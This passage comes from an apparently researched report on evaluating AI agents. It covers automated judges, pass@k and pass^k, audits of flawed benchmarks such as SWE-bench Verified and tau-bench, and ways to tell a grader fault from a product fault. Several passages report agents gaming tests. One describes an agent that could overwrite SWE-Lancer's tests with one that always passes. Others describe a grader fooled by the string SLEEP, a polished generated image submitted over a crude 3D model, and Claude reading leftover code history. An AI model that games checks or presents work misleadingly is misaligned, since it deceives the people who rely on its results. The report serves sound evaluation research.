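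Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the index's developers tried replacing it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a judge that opens the agent's and the freelancer's files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the result. The developers adjusted its strictness until its overall pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then used it on two newer models:

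| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge recognized every success by GPT-5.5, it must have passed at least 12% of that model's failures, compared with at most about 3% for the earlier agents. This is at least a fourfold increase, which fits Li's finding that judges pass more of the failures of stronger agents. The judge still ranked the agents much as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but a company deciding whether to hire a freelancer needs to know whether the agent's success rate is 6% or 18%.

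The failures had also become harder to spot. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, while the 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to inspect the 3D model to notice the problem. The Center for AI Safety argues that this takes skill with professional software that the agents lack.

A model may also average a high score on a detailed rubric without producing any work that is ready to use. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average in October. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models a month later, including the two that lead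 Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

### Comparing scores with live results

A company with a live product can check its evaluation scores against results from its own customers. It can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to the old or new version, or look at ratings, retention and whether support tickets stay resolved. Anthropic recommends all of these alongside automated evaluation, but its guide gives no figures on how often the methods agree. METR's study and the Remote Labor Index don't provide such figures either, because both rely on paid reviewers.

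The company could produce such figures from its own records. For individual conversations, it can compare the judge's verdict with what happened later, such as whether the customer contacted support about the same problem within a week. For whole versions, it can compare the change in judge score with the change in the live result, but this takes many releases. If ten releases show a correlation of 0.6 between the two changes, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 50 releases, it would run from 0.39 to 0.75. Companies also tend to release only versions that scored well. This excludes the low-scoring versions where the judge may have been most useful, and it usually makes the correlation look weaker.

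Live results also have faults. Anthropic notes that A/B tests take days or weeks and do not show why a metric changed, while user feedback comes from a self-selected minority who mostly report severe problems. Users can also make the same mistakes as a judge. For example, a customer who is told that a refund is on its way may give five stars before finding out that none was issued.

People can even misjudge whether a tool helps them at work. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes METR's 2025 experiment, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had sped them up. At the time, leading models could already solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. The slowdown is weak evidence about current agents, which are far more capable. METR tried to update the finding but could not get reliable results, partly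 because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI, even for a control group.

### Once in three tries, or every time

Users also differ in how many failures they can tolerate, and two common measures reflect this. Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds every time. For an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, pass^3 is the 42% mentioned earlier, while pass@3 is about 98% (1 − 0.25³).

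Pass@k suits work where someone can easily pick out the good attempt, such as designing a logo or doing a calculation that is quick to check. It overstates the value of an agent whose attempts take effect immediately, since a customer gains little from one correct refund after two wrong ones.

To estimate either measure, a team usually runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, give the standard formula for pass@k, and pass^k has a matching one:

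pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, there are ten ways to choose three of the five runs. All ten include at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Four of the ten contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. The team then averages these estimates over all the tasks.

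Agents with the same average success rate can differ in pass^k, the chance of succeeding at a task on all k attempts. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time on every task, its pass^3 is 42%. If it always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and never on the rest, its pass^3 is 75%. The second agent is much more useful to a company that can learn which tasks not to give it.

Real agents often fall between these cases. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails. The agent succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 tasks at least once. The task it never solved accounts for three of the five failures, and the other two affected one or two tasks, so the agent solved 18 or 19 tasks (86% or 90%) every time. If the failures had been spread at random, it would be expected to solve about 78% of tasks every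 time (0.92³).

These measures can also magnify a judge's errors. Suppose an agent always fails a task and the judge passes 30% of failures. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of three runs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Pass^k magnifies wrongful failures instead, so an agent that always succeeds would get a pass^3 of only about 73% from a judge that fails 10% of successes. Judges often repeat the same mistake on similar runs, which would bring these figures closer to the single-run rates of 30% and 90%.

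### What a failure costs, and which tasks count

A success rate counts every failure equally, even when some do much more harm than others. In a hypothetical example, agent A resolves 90 of 100 requests and passes the other ten to a person, at a cost of $5 each. Agent B resolves 94, passes on four, and wrongly cancels two bookings, at a cost of $200 each. B has the higher success rate, but its failures cost $420 and A's cost $50. If a judge missed the forbidden cancellations and counted them as successes, B's score would rise to 96%.

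The mix of tasks in a test can change which agent ranks higher, even when the judge scores every task correctly. Suppose one agent succeeds at 90% of refunds and 60% of address changes, and another succeeds at 75% of refunds and 80% of address changes. On a test with equal numbers of each, the second agent scores higher, 77.5% to 75%. In a shop where four out of five requests are refunds, the first scores higher, 84% to 76%. A team can correct for this by weighting test results to match its own traffic, as long as the test includes each kind of request.

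An agent's results can depend on the user as well as the request. Someone who knows the product may give an agent all the details at once, while a new customer may leave out half of them. Chong and colleagues run the same task with a simulated expert and a simulated non-expert, so that any difference in results comes from the user's behavior rather than the task. An agent that never asks clarifying questions may do well with the expert and badly with the non-expert.

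*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) gives an example of how poorly scores on one set of tasks may predict scores on another. Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, built a test of routine office work such as searching text files, analyzing spreadsheets and querying databases. Llama 3.1 70B scored 73.4% on it, slightly above Qwen2.5 72B's 71.1%. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, Llama scored 15% and Qwen scored 35%. Across the 18 models with published scores on both tests, the rank correlation works out to about 0.06.

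That result comes from only 18 models, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.5. Most of them are open models from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not generalize to others. Their telecom scores all lie between 10% and 35%, so small differences decide the ranks. Roig's test also consists of generated tasks, and it has not been checked against results in real companies either. Even so, a telecom score is a poor basis for choosing an agent to analyze spreadsheets.

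### How benchmark designers justify their targets

Benchmark designers usually say what they want to measure, but they check less often whether they have measured it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined their target, but nearly half of those definitions were contested ("harmlessness", for example, can mean many things). Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition of their target.

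Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured its target. The reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, including authors' arguments that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

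The review's percentages are approximate because coding the papers required judgment. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.524. Most of the benchmarks test single answers rather than agents, and only 17.1% used a language model as a judge, so newer agent benchmarks may do better or worse.

Bean and colleagues recommend that evaluation designers define precisely what they want to measure, list what that definition leaves out and measure its parts separately. Anthropic describes a similar approach at Descript, a video-editing software company, which tests its editing agent on whether it avoids breaking things, does what the user asked and does it well. With separate scores, the company can see which of these has changed and later compare each score with what its users do.

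### What automated scores are good for

Automated scores can be useful without predicting a merge or a sale. In METR's study, only one of 27 issues had a change that failed the tests but was accepted by maintainers. METR did not choose the changes at random, but the result suggests that very little usable work failed the tests. A developer could reasonably discard changes that fail the tests and have a person review the rest.

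Automated evaluations are also fast. A team can run one on every change to its agent, under the same conditions each time, and find out within hours whether a new model is worth adopting. Anthropic reports that teams without evaluations can spend weeks testing each new model.

A regression suite contains tasks that the agent already handles, so the agent's score should stay close to 100%, and a drop suggests that the latest change broke something. The score can be useful without predicting how satisfied customers will be, as long as it falls when the agent stops doing something they rely on.

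Finding the same fault in a live product would harm users. Suppose a change to the prompt lowers an agent's success rate from 95% to 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an A/B test needs about 430 customers on each version, and around 20 of those on the new version would have a failure that the old version would have avoided. An automated suite could run a similar number of attempts before release without affecting anyone, if it includes the kind of task that broke and the grader can detect the failure.

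## How often is a recorded failure the fault of the test?

An agent can fail a test because the task is impossible as written, the grader rejects good work, or the evaluation software never calls the grader. Developers usually look for the cause in the agent, but audits from 2025 and 2026 found all three problems in well-known benchmarks. In a sample of 150 failed computer-use runs, about 15% of the fail verdicts were wrong, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a widely used coding benchmark are broken. The audits also found many tests that pass bad work. Developers are less likely to notice those, because they investigate failures more often than successes.

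### Tasks that correct work can't pass

OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it reviewed, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. It picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

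In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that names the function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three bugs.

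The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 struggled with them. About 82 of those tasks were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of that benchmark. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two separate ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers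 reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorted the defects into four types:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- **Misleading prompts** point toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.
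- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass.

OpenAI put the overall share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The two reviews are not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the pipeline's analysis after forming a first opinion. Both also covered only the flagged tasks, so they would miss any defects in the other 445.

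Models can pass some broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks. By the pipeline's count, about 170 tasks have defects other than low coverage, so the model must have passed at least 26 of them. It might have guessed what the tests required, or seen the solution in training. In the earlier audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled roughly which version of the Django web framework had introduced an option that the tests required but the description did not. Passing a task like this is poor evidence of programming skill.

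Tasks can also break after release. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, no longer worked because websites had changed. The grading code relied on page elements that had moved or disappeared. This lowered the score of the best open-source agent on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

### Graders that reject good work

Researchers can estimate how often fail verdicts are wrong by checking a sample of recorded failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for 150 public runs on five benchmarks. Two language models labelled every run from its screenshots, actions and stated reasoning. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs independently, including all those on which the models disagreed, and a majority vote settled the remaining disagreements.

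| Benchmark | Failures checked | Grader wrong | Task broken | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. The rates for single benchmarks are much less certain. The audit found five wrong verdicts out of 23 for WebArena, so the true rate there could be from about 10% to 42%. It found none for WorkArena, but the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

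WebArena and AssistantBench have the same rate of failures caused by the test, but they need different repairs. WebArena's grader rejected correct answers, such as a list of five recommended books that met the request. A better grader would not have helped on AssistantBench, where agents ran into CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and search engines that no longer worked.

Reviewers often disagreed about which verdicts were wrong. On the 104 runs that people also labelled, one model judged 7.7% of the fail verdicts wrong, while one group of people judged 20.2% wrong. These runs were harder than average because they included every run on which the models disagreed. The two models found 14 and 10 grader errors with screenshots, but 8 and 6 without them.

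The overall error rate of 15.3% is consistent with the finding by Lù and colleagues that rule-based graders rejected 44% of successful web runs, because the first figure is a share of recorded failures and the second is a share of successful runs. In every 100 of those web runs, about 27 succeeded, and the rules rejected 12 of those 27. The rules also rejected about 70 of the 73 real failures, so 12 of the 82 recorded failures, or about 15%, were wrong. The close match is partly coincidence, because the 15.3% also includes broken tasks and desktop runs. On the web benchmarks alone, Dong and colleagues found grader errors in 8 of 93 failures, or 9%.

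Another way to find wrong labels is to check where a good judge disagrees with the benchmark. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a judge that inspects screenshots, files and databases, and gives no verdict when the evidence is insufficient. On 814 recorded phone, desktop and web runs, it contradicted the benchmark's label 81 times. A model from another family then judged those 81 runs without seeing either verdict. It agreed with VeriCUA's judge on 51 and with the benchmark on 20, and left 10 undecided.

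If the second model was right, at least 6% of the 814 labels were wrong. That figure includes both passes and fails, and it leaves out any errors that VeriCUA shared with the benchmark or did not judge. It is based only on models' judgments. A third model agreed with VeriCUA in 34 of the 51 cases that it decided.

Wrong benchmark labels can make a judge look worse than it is. In a separate test on 361 OSWorld runs, VeriCUA passed 28 of the roughly 201 runs that the official grader had failed, an apparent false-pass rate of 14%. But Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of those 28 runs had succeeded. That would leave about 10 false passes among roughly 183 real failures, or about 5%.

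Some official graders are themselves automated judges. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, has a model check each answer against a list of facts. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this judge on all 500 tasks. Given the same input twice at temperature zero, a setting meant to make output as repeatable as possible, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it rejected answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted answers that were 6% off on 40.

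The judge may have rejected some of those paraphrases only because its verdicts are inconsistent. If it can give different verdicts on identical inputs for 14% of tasks, one trial per task isn't enough to determine how many rejections the new wording caused.

### Runs that never reached the grader

Even with a sound task and an accurate grader, a test can give wrong results if the code around them fails. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined published records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests many agents with shared software. HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for the benchmark, and Generalist, designed for many kinds of work. On the 41 tasks that require looking up or changing data, Generalist scored 13 points lower. A reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose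 scaffolds are worse at customer service.

Most of the difference came from how conversations ended. τ-bench grades a run only after the conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent calls a closing tool, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist agent sent one last message and exited. Unless it had transferred the customer, the run usually ended without a stop signal. The grader then never ran, and HAL's software stored a score of zero. As a result, HAL graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's.

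Liu graded the missing runs by replaying the agent's recorded actions and applying the benchmark's own rules. Generalist's average score over all nine models rose from 0.30 to 0.43, closing the 13-point gap with Tool-Calling. Tool-Calling still did better with seven of the models, mostly by small margins, and Generalist was about ten points ahead with the other two.

The new score is fairer to Generalist, but most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking things up, and an agent can pass many of those by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, but the evidence for that gain is stronger because all 23 newly passed runs contain the required change.

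Another error let Liu identify which runs had reached the grader. τ-bench's grader works out the correct final state by carrying out the correct actions in the environment the agent used. The software adds these actions to the agent's list, and HAL archived that list as a record of what the agent did. The grader's actions appear in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent never called a tool but the full correct sequence appears, so a judge reading one of them could reasonably pass an agent that took no actions.

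The leaderboard's cost figures were also wrong because HAL's software counted some model calls twice. This exactly doubled the reported token use in 70 of 134 runs and did not affect 46.

### Old runs, new grading code

When maintainers fix a grader, they can apply the new code to old runs so that scores are comparable. This can change a ranking even when the fix is correct. After an announced fix to τ²-bench's banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A new release changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu re-graded 800 older runs, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The changes in models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points.

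The largest error affected four files of telecom runs from an agent working in "solo mode", without a simulated customer. The re-grading command detected this mode by checking for one particular agent name, but these files contained a slightly different one, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to those tools failed, and the scores dropped by 59 to 82 points. The command printed warnings about individual calls but still returned a score.

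Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. The maintainers reproduced all three in their own archive and had added notes to the leaderboard by early October. In one note, they describe Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. In another, they warn that the action lists contain the grader's actions. But the published scores and archived records have not changed, so people who downloaded them earlier may never see the notes. As of November 3, the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and nobody had merged a proposed fix for the solo-mode error.

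Liu also had to correct the audit itself, because its first version looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record and missed 73 Generalist runs that had reached the grader. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of runs they graded next to each score. In this case, readers would have seen the problem immediately from "0.30, with 51% graded".

### Tests that pass bad work

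Wrong passes are at least as serious as wrong failures, and in several audits they were more common. Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks in 2025. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. OSWorld's outdated Chrome tasks caused it to underestimate agents' performance, but most of the other effects the team measured were overestimates.

KernelBench asks agents to write fast code for graphics processors. Its grader ran each program on random numbers but never varied the size or memory layout of the data. Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs from an earlier study and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 points. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. To detect one kind of attack, its grader searched the database log for the command `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by including the command anywhere,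 even if the command never ran. This inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 points.

Some flaws let an agent pass without doing any of the work. The coding benchmark SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file, but an agent could overwrite files in the archive without the password. It could score 100% by replacing the tests with one that always passes. Zhu and colleagues showed that this was possible, but not that any agent had done it.

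Zhang and colleagues looked for lenient graders by adding small errors to correct solutions. On τ²-bench, they removed one step from the correct sequence of actions or changed one detail, which should make a run fail. The graders for 33 of the 146 airline and banking tasks accepted at least one of these faulty versions. On average, those graders rejected only 53% of the faulty versions. On another 24 airline tasks, an agent that does nothing passes the database check.

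None of the 146 tasks rejected a correct solution with a harmless addition, such as an extra lookup. But in Im's human-labelled sample of airline and retail runs, the database check failed about 20% of the successful ones. Real agents probably depart from the reference solution in more ways than an extra lookup.

DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written tests, had the strongest official graders that Zhang and colleagues examined. Even so, on 36 of its 106 usable tasks, the graders gave full marks to the reference solution with one block of code missing. The graders for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, accepted a defective output on 6 of the 33 tasks the researchers could check.

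They also had a language model read the grading code for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult professional work. A second model tried to refute each suspected defect, and 158 defects survived. Of these, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. The others included missing checks and crashes. One grader gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another gave a solution zero for using a job scheduler's standard syntax.

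Those 158 findings are suspected defects, and one task can have several. The researchers built test cases for 70 of them, which confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' setup. Counting only confirmed defects, 27 of the 82 tasks had a faulty grader.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found that strict tests and incomplete prompts outnumbered lenient tests. Developers wrote the tests to check one particular code change, so the tests often depend on the details of that change, which may partly explain the result. But the audit may also have missed many lenient tests, because its pipeline drew on records of failed attempts, which are a poor place to look for incorrect solutions that passed. The engineers labelled low coverage as the main issue in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the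 pipeline's 4.1%.

A lenient grader distorts scores only when agents submit the kind of bad work that it accepts. Tests with deliberately damaged solutions can reveal a gap in a grader, but not how often agents benefit from it. Real submissions to SWE-bench Verified provide some evidence of how often this happens. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, which found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect code. Correcting those results changed 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions. The maintainers' rejections in METR's review also suggest that agents benefit from lenient grading, although many of the rejections were about code quality.

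### Why one average would be misleading

These audits differ in what they count and how they select it, so their results shouldn't be combined into a single estimate of how often a test is wrong.

| Audit | What it examined | How the sample was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks | Tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% of tasks flawed |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 731 tasks | Filter first, then review of 286 tasks | 27.4% or 34.1% of all tasks broken |
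| Dong and colleagues | 150 runs | Random sample of recorded failures | 15.3% of fail verdicts wrong |
| Sun and colleagues | 814 runs | Disagreements between VeriCUA and the label | 6% of labels probably wrong |
| Liu, HAL airline | Runs by one scaffold | All published runs | 49% of runs not graded |
| Zhang and colleagues, Agents' Last Exam | 82 tasks | Public tasks that run without a display | 33% of tasks with a confirmed grader defect |

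The 59.4% comes from tasks that looked suspicious in advance, so it is much higher than the rate for the whole benchmark. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit doesn't measure how often runs wrongly passed. Their web runs came from the collection that Lù and colleagues had labelled, so averaging the two studies' results would count some evidence twice.

The share of broken tasks in a benchmark also differs from the share of wrong verdicts. When an agent does bad work on a task with an overly strict test, the failing verdict is right even though the task is broken. But one strict test can produce dozens of wrong verdicts if many good agents are run on it.

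### The effect of better agents

Even for one benchmark with fixed tasks, the share of failures that are the test's fault changes as agents improve. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 200 tasks are broken in a way that makes every solution fail, and the other 180 are sound. As agents solve more of the sound tasks, the 20 broken ones make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

| Success rate on sound tasks | Reported score | Real failures | Failures due to broken tasks | Share due to broken tasks |
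|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| 80% | 72% | 36 | 20 | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 9 | 20 | 69% |

Every row uses the same benchmark, but broken tasks cause most of the strongest agent's failures, while the weakest agent's failures are mostly real mistakes.

On SWE-bench Verified, flawed tasks may account for more than half of the failures of a model that scores 80.9%. Such a model fails about 95 of the 500 tasks. If it solved 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, as GPT-5.2 apparently did, the other 51 would be among those failures.

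When a grader sometimes rejects good work, the share of its fail verdicts that are wrong also rises as agents improve, because better agents give it more good work to reject. In the web runs that Lù and colleagues studied, agents succeeded 27% of the time, and about 15% of the rule-based grader's fail verdicts were wrong. If agents succeeded in 80% of runs and the grader kept the same error rates on successful and failed runs, about 65% of its fail verdicts would be wrong.

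Lenient tests inflate the scores of weak agents most. If 20 tasks in a 200-task benchmark passed any submission, an agent that could solve 5% of the others would pass 29 tasks, and 20 of those passes would be undeserved. An agent that could solve 95% of the others would pass 191, with the same 20 undeserved. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returned empty responses outscored one based on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

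The 15.3% figure comes from web runs by agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If nobody has repaired those benchmarks, they are probably at fault for a larger share of a current agent's failures on them.

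## How can a team tell a faulty evaluation from a faulty product?

When an agent fails a test, its developers need to know whether to repair the agent or the test. There are four possible answers, shown here for an agent that fails a refund task:

- **Product fault:** the agent refunded the wrong order.
- **Grader fault:** the refund was right, but the grader rejected the way the agent wrote the amount.
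- **Broken task or environment:** the order in the request doesn't exist, or the refund tool crashed.
- **Unclear or wrong specification:** the agent refunded the customer in store credit, and nobody had decided whether that was acceptable.

A failure can have more than one cause. If the refund tool crashed and the agent then told the customer the money was on its way, both the environment and the product need fixing.

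### Seven checks, in order

The cheapest checks come first, and the later ones need people.

| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the grader ran | No verdict exists | Environment fault; the run is missing data |
| 2. Repeat the grading, then the run | The grader changes its verdict on the same record | Grader fault |
| | The agent succeeds on some attempts | Unreliable agent or unstable environment |
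| 3. Grade a known good solution and some bad ones | The good one fails | Grader fault or broken task |
| | A bad one passes | Lenient grader, so its passes need checking too |
| 4. Read the trajectory | The agent had what it needed and made a mistake | Product fault |
| | A tool or website failed first | Environment fault |
| 5. Ask someone who hasn't seen the verdict | They pass the run | Grader fault or unclear specification |
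| 6. Try a different kind of grader | It disagrees | One grader is wrong or lacks evidence |
| 7. Ask whether a user would mind | No | Wrong specification |

Software can do the first three checks for every task. People can then read a sample of the failures that remain.

Three failed runs don't show that an agent can't do a task, because an agent that succeeds 20% of the time fails three runs in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). Each repeat should also start from a clean copy of the environment. Anthropic warns that leftover files or a shortage of memory can make several runs fail together, and found that Claude sometimes gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier runs. In a separate experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, Anthropic gave the test environment up to five times as much memory, which raised scores by 1.54 points. This small difference could change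 which of two versions scores higher if they are a point apart.

The bad solutions should include mistakes that an agent might really make. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds test tasks automatically and checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. Over 1,451 rounds of building, 349 drafts failed these checks. A model then reviewed the drafts that had passed and rejected 638, more than half of them. The most common problem it found was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work. Neither the reference solution nor an idle agent would take such a shortcut, so running only those two can't reveal it.

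A reference solution can also hide a defect in the evaluation if its author knows what the grader checks. Anthropic describes Terminal-Bench tasks whose instructions required a script but didn't specify where to save it, though the tests checked only one location. A reference solution saved there would pass. It is safer to have someone solve the task from the instructions alone.

Reading a trajectory often produces a convincing explanation of an error, but the explanation may not predict when the error will happen again. Huang and colleagues tested such explanations by building new tasks that kept the suspected trigger and changed the rest. For example, if an agent analyzed a spreadsheet and stopped without saving its report, the new task might ask for a database query and a saved file. They tested 94 explanations on at least three new tasks each, using a model to decide whether each error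 was the same one. The error never recurred in 48 cases, and it recurred in at least two thirds of the tasks in only 20. An error that doesn't recur may still be the agent's fault, but redesigning the product around it would be premature.

The blind reviewer needs the request, the policy, the trajectory and the final state, but not the verdict or the agent's name. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict and could pass the task themselves. If two careful reviewers disagree, the specification is probably unclear.

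A different grader helps most when it uses different evidence. If a judge marked a refund task as failed after reading the conversation, checking the database for the refund is more informative than having a second judge read the same conversation.

### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% at first and 95% after changes to the test. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, describes the steps in between. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

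| Scaffold and grading | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, original grading | 42% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code, original grading | 78% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code, after regrading 8 tasks and removing 1 | 95% | 42 of 44 |

The new scaffold added 36 of the 53 points gained, and the grading fixes added the other 17. The fixes might have added a different amount under the old scaffold, but the developers describe regrading only the Claude Code run.

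The worst grading error came from a sensible method for setting the range of accepted answers. The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around their results. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected tiny rounding differences. In Anthropic's example, the reference answer was 96.124991… and the grader rejected 96.12. Other tasks had instructions with more than one valid reading, and one needed a dataset that was no longer online. The developers would have caught the rounding error by grading a correctly rounded answer, and the missing dataset by rerunning the reference solution.

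On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had ten recorded failures before fixes to the test and two afterwards. The test was therefore at fault in eight of the ten, a much higher share than the 15% that auditors found in failures by older web and desktop agents. The best agents scored around 20% when the developers built CORE-Bench, and many of the grading errors appeared only when a stronger agent began solving tasks correctly in ways the developers hadn't expected.

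The 36 points lost to the scaffold count as a product fault only if the scaffold is part of the product. For a company that sells CORE-Agent with Opus 4.5 inside, 42% was a roughly fair result, apart from any grading errors. For someone asking whether Opus 4.5 can reproduce papers, the scaffold was part of the test and made the model look much weaker than it was.

No scaffold was best for every model. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent, ahead of Opus 4.5, but 42% with Claude Code, 36 points behind Opus 4.5. The developers don't know why, but they suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

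### When following the instructions fails the test

Anthropic also describes a fault in the benchmark behind METR's task-length estimates. The instructions for several tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required the agent to exceed it. Claude models that stopped at the target failed, while models that ignored the stated goal and kept going did better.

Suppose a task asks for a program that runs within 10 seconds, but the grader accepts only times below 10. Testing the grader with a reference solution that takes 8 seconds wouldn't reveal the mismatch, and neither would repeating the grading. A solution that takes exactly 10 seconds would reveal it, because the grader would reject a program that meets the stated requirement.

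The repair depends on what METR wanted to measure. If the instructions were right, METR needs to change the grader to accept the score stated in them. If METR wanted agents to go as far as possible, it needs to put that in the instructions and rerun every agent. Until METR fixes the fault, it also distorts comparisons between models, because it penalizes only those that follow the instructions.

Opus 4.5's failure on the flight-booking task, where it used a policy loophole in the customer's favor, is harder to classify. The grader applied its expected answer correctly, the agent wasn't confused, and the customer would presumably be happy. The remaining possible fault is in the task specification, which didn't anticipate this solution.

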